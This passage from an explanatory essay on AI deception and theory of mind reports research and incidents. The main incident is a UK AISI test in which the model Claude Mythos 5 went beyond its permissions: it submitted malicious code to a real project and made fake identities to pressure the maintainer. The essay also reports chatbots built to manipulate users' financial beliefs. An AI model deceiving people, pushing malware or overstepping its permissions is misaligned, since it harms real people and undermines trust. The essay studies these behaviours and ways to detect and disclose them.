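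None of this shows that Gemini planned around what people believed. The researchers didn't vary the information it had about its listeners, and a model can malign an outside group without modeling the listener's beliefs. Some of Gemini's advantage over the cards may not have come from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people understand the technical details of the investments.

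### The fake accounts

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person during a hacking exercise that gave it no permission to do so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running the exercise. In one run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. According to the institute's statement, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, the maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the maintainer gave a warning, the model replied, "I don't think your warning is fair."

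Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, though most of these were less serious. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it accepts that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The institute found no evidence of harm.

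The fake accounts are better evidence of planning than a flattering reply would be, because they help only if the maintainer takes them for different people, and giving the user's claims too much weight can't explain them. But a model that had read about similar attacks could copy the method without working out what this maintainer believed. Many articles describe the attack on the XZ Utils software that came to light in 2024, in which several accounts that were probably fake pressed the maintainer to hand over control. The model's complaint about the warning did respond to something this maintainer had written, but protesting is also a standard reply to an accusation.

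*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October 2026, replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. This is alarming evidence about whether knowledge of harm restrains the model, but it doesn't show whether the model tracks beliefs. To test that, the replay would have to change what the maintainer knows. If the maintainer wrote that all the accounts belonged to one person, a model planning around the maintainer's beliefs should stop using them, while a model following a fixed procedure might continue.

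### Teaching and noticing deception

Premise 2 applies to true beliefs as much as to false ones. A chatbot that sets out to correct the teacher is also trying to change what the teacher believes. Slater and colleagues describe an assistant that shows its user the latest flight data so that the user realises a friend's plane will be late. Winnie Street, one of their co-authors, argued in 2024 that theory of mind in language models brings opportunities as well as risks, since it could help a model work out what people want from it.

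Noticing that someone is being misled also seems to require modeling their beliefs. A fraudulent email works by getting the reader to believe something false, and an assistant has to recognize that belief to warn the reader. Saad and colleagues tried to train this skill using Avalon, a game in which two of five players secretly sabotage the group and the others have to identify them. They compiled 5,000 remarks, most written by language models, from 250 games. For every round, they added an investigator's reasoning about what each player believed and, for strong suspects, what that player wanted the others to believe.

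They then trained Qwen3-8B on this material. On new games of the same kind, it identified deceivers better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and matched Claude Opus 5.5. It also did better than the untrained model on 20 games between people. The improvement over the untrained model could come from any part of the training, including practice at the game, so it isn't clear evidence that reasoning about beliefs helped.

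If these skills rely on the same capacity, removing it to prevent deception would probably make the model worse at teaching and at guarding against fraud. The model could still learn tricks like those in the favourite-colour experiment, which don't need it.

### Telling people about the tactics

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and warn the person. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden and harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. The chatbot was adapted from one in the PUPPET experiments. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on labels marked each manipulative reply. They could click to see the relevant phrase, how it might be influencing them, and the aim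 it might serve.

Without the disclosures, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot was steering them, compared with 3.3 points with the disclosures. Participants who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among those who didn't. But they questioned its motives in fewer than one message in twenty, and 40 percent of their messages offered no resistance.

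This is a large effect for a simple measure, but everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot. If the notice simply made people distrust whatever they read, it would protect them here but also lead them to reject good advice from an honest chatbot. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the general notice from that of the detailed explanations.

The disclosures also relied on information that users normally don't have. Before each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and an aim, and the labels came from that plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Tactics may be hard to identify from text partly because the same sentence can be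 honest advice or manipulation, depending on the speaker's aim.
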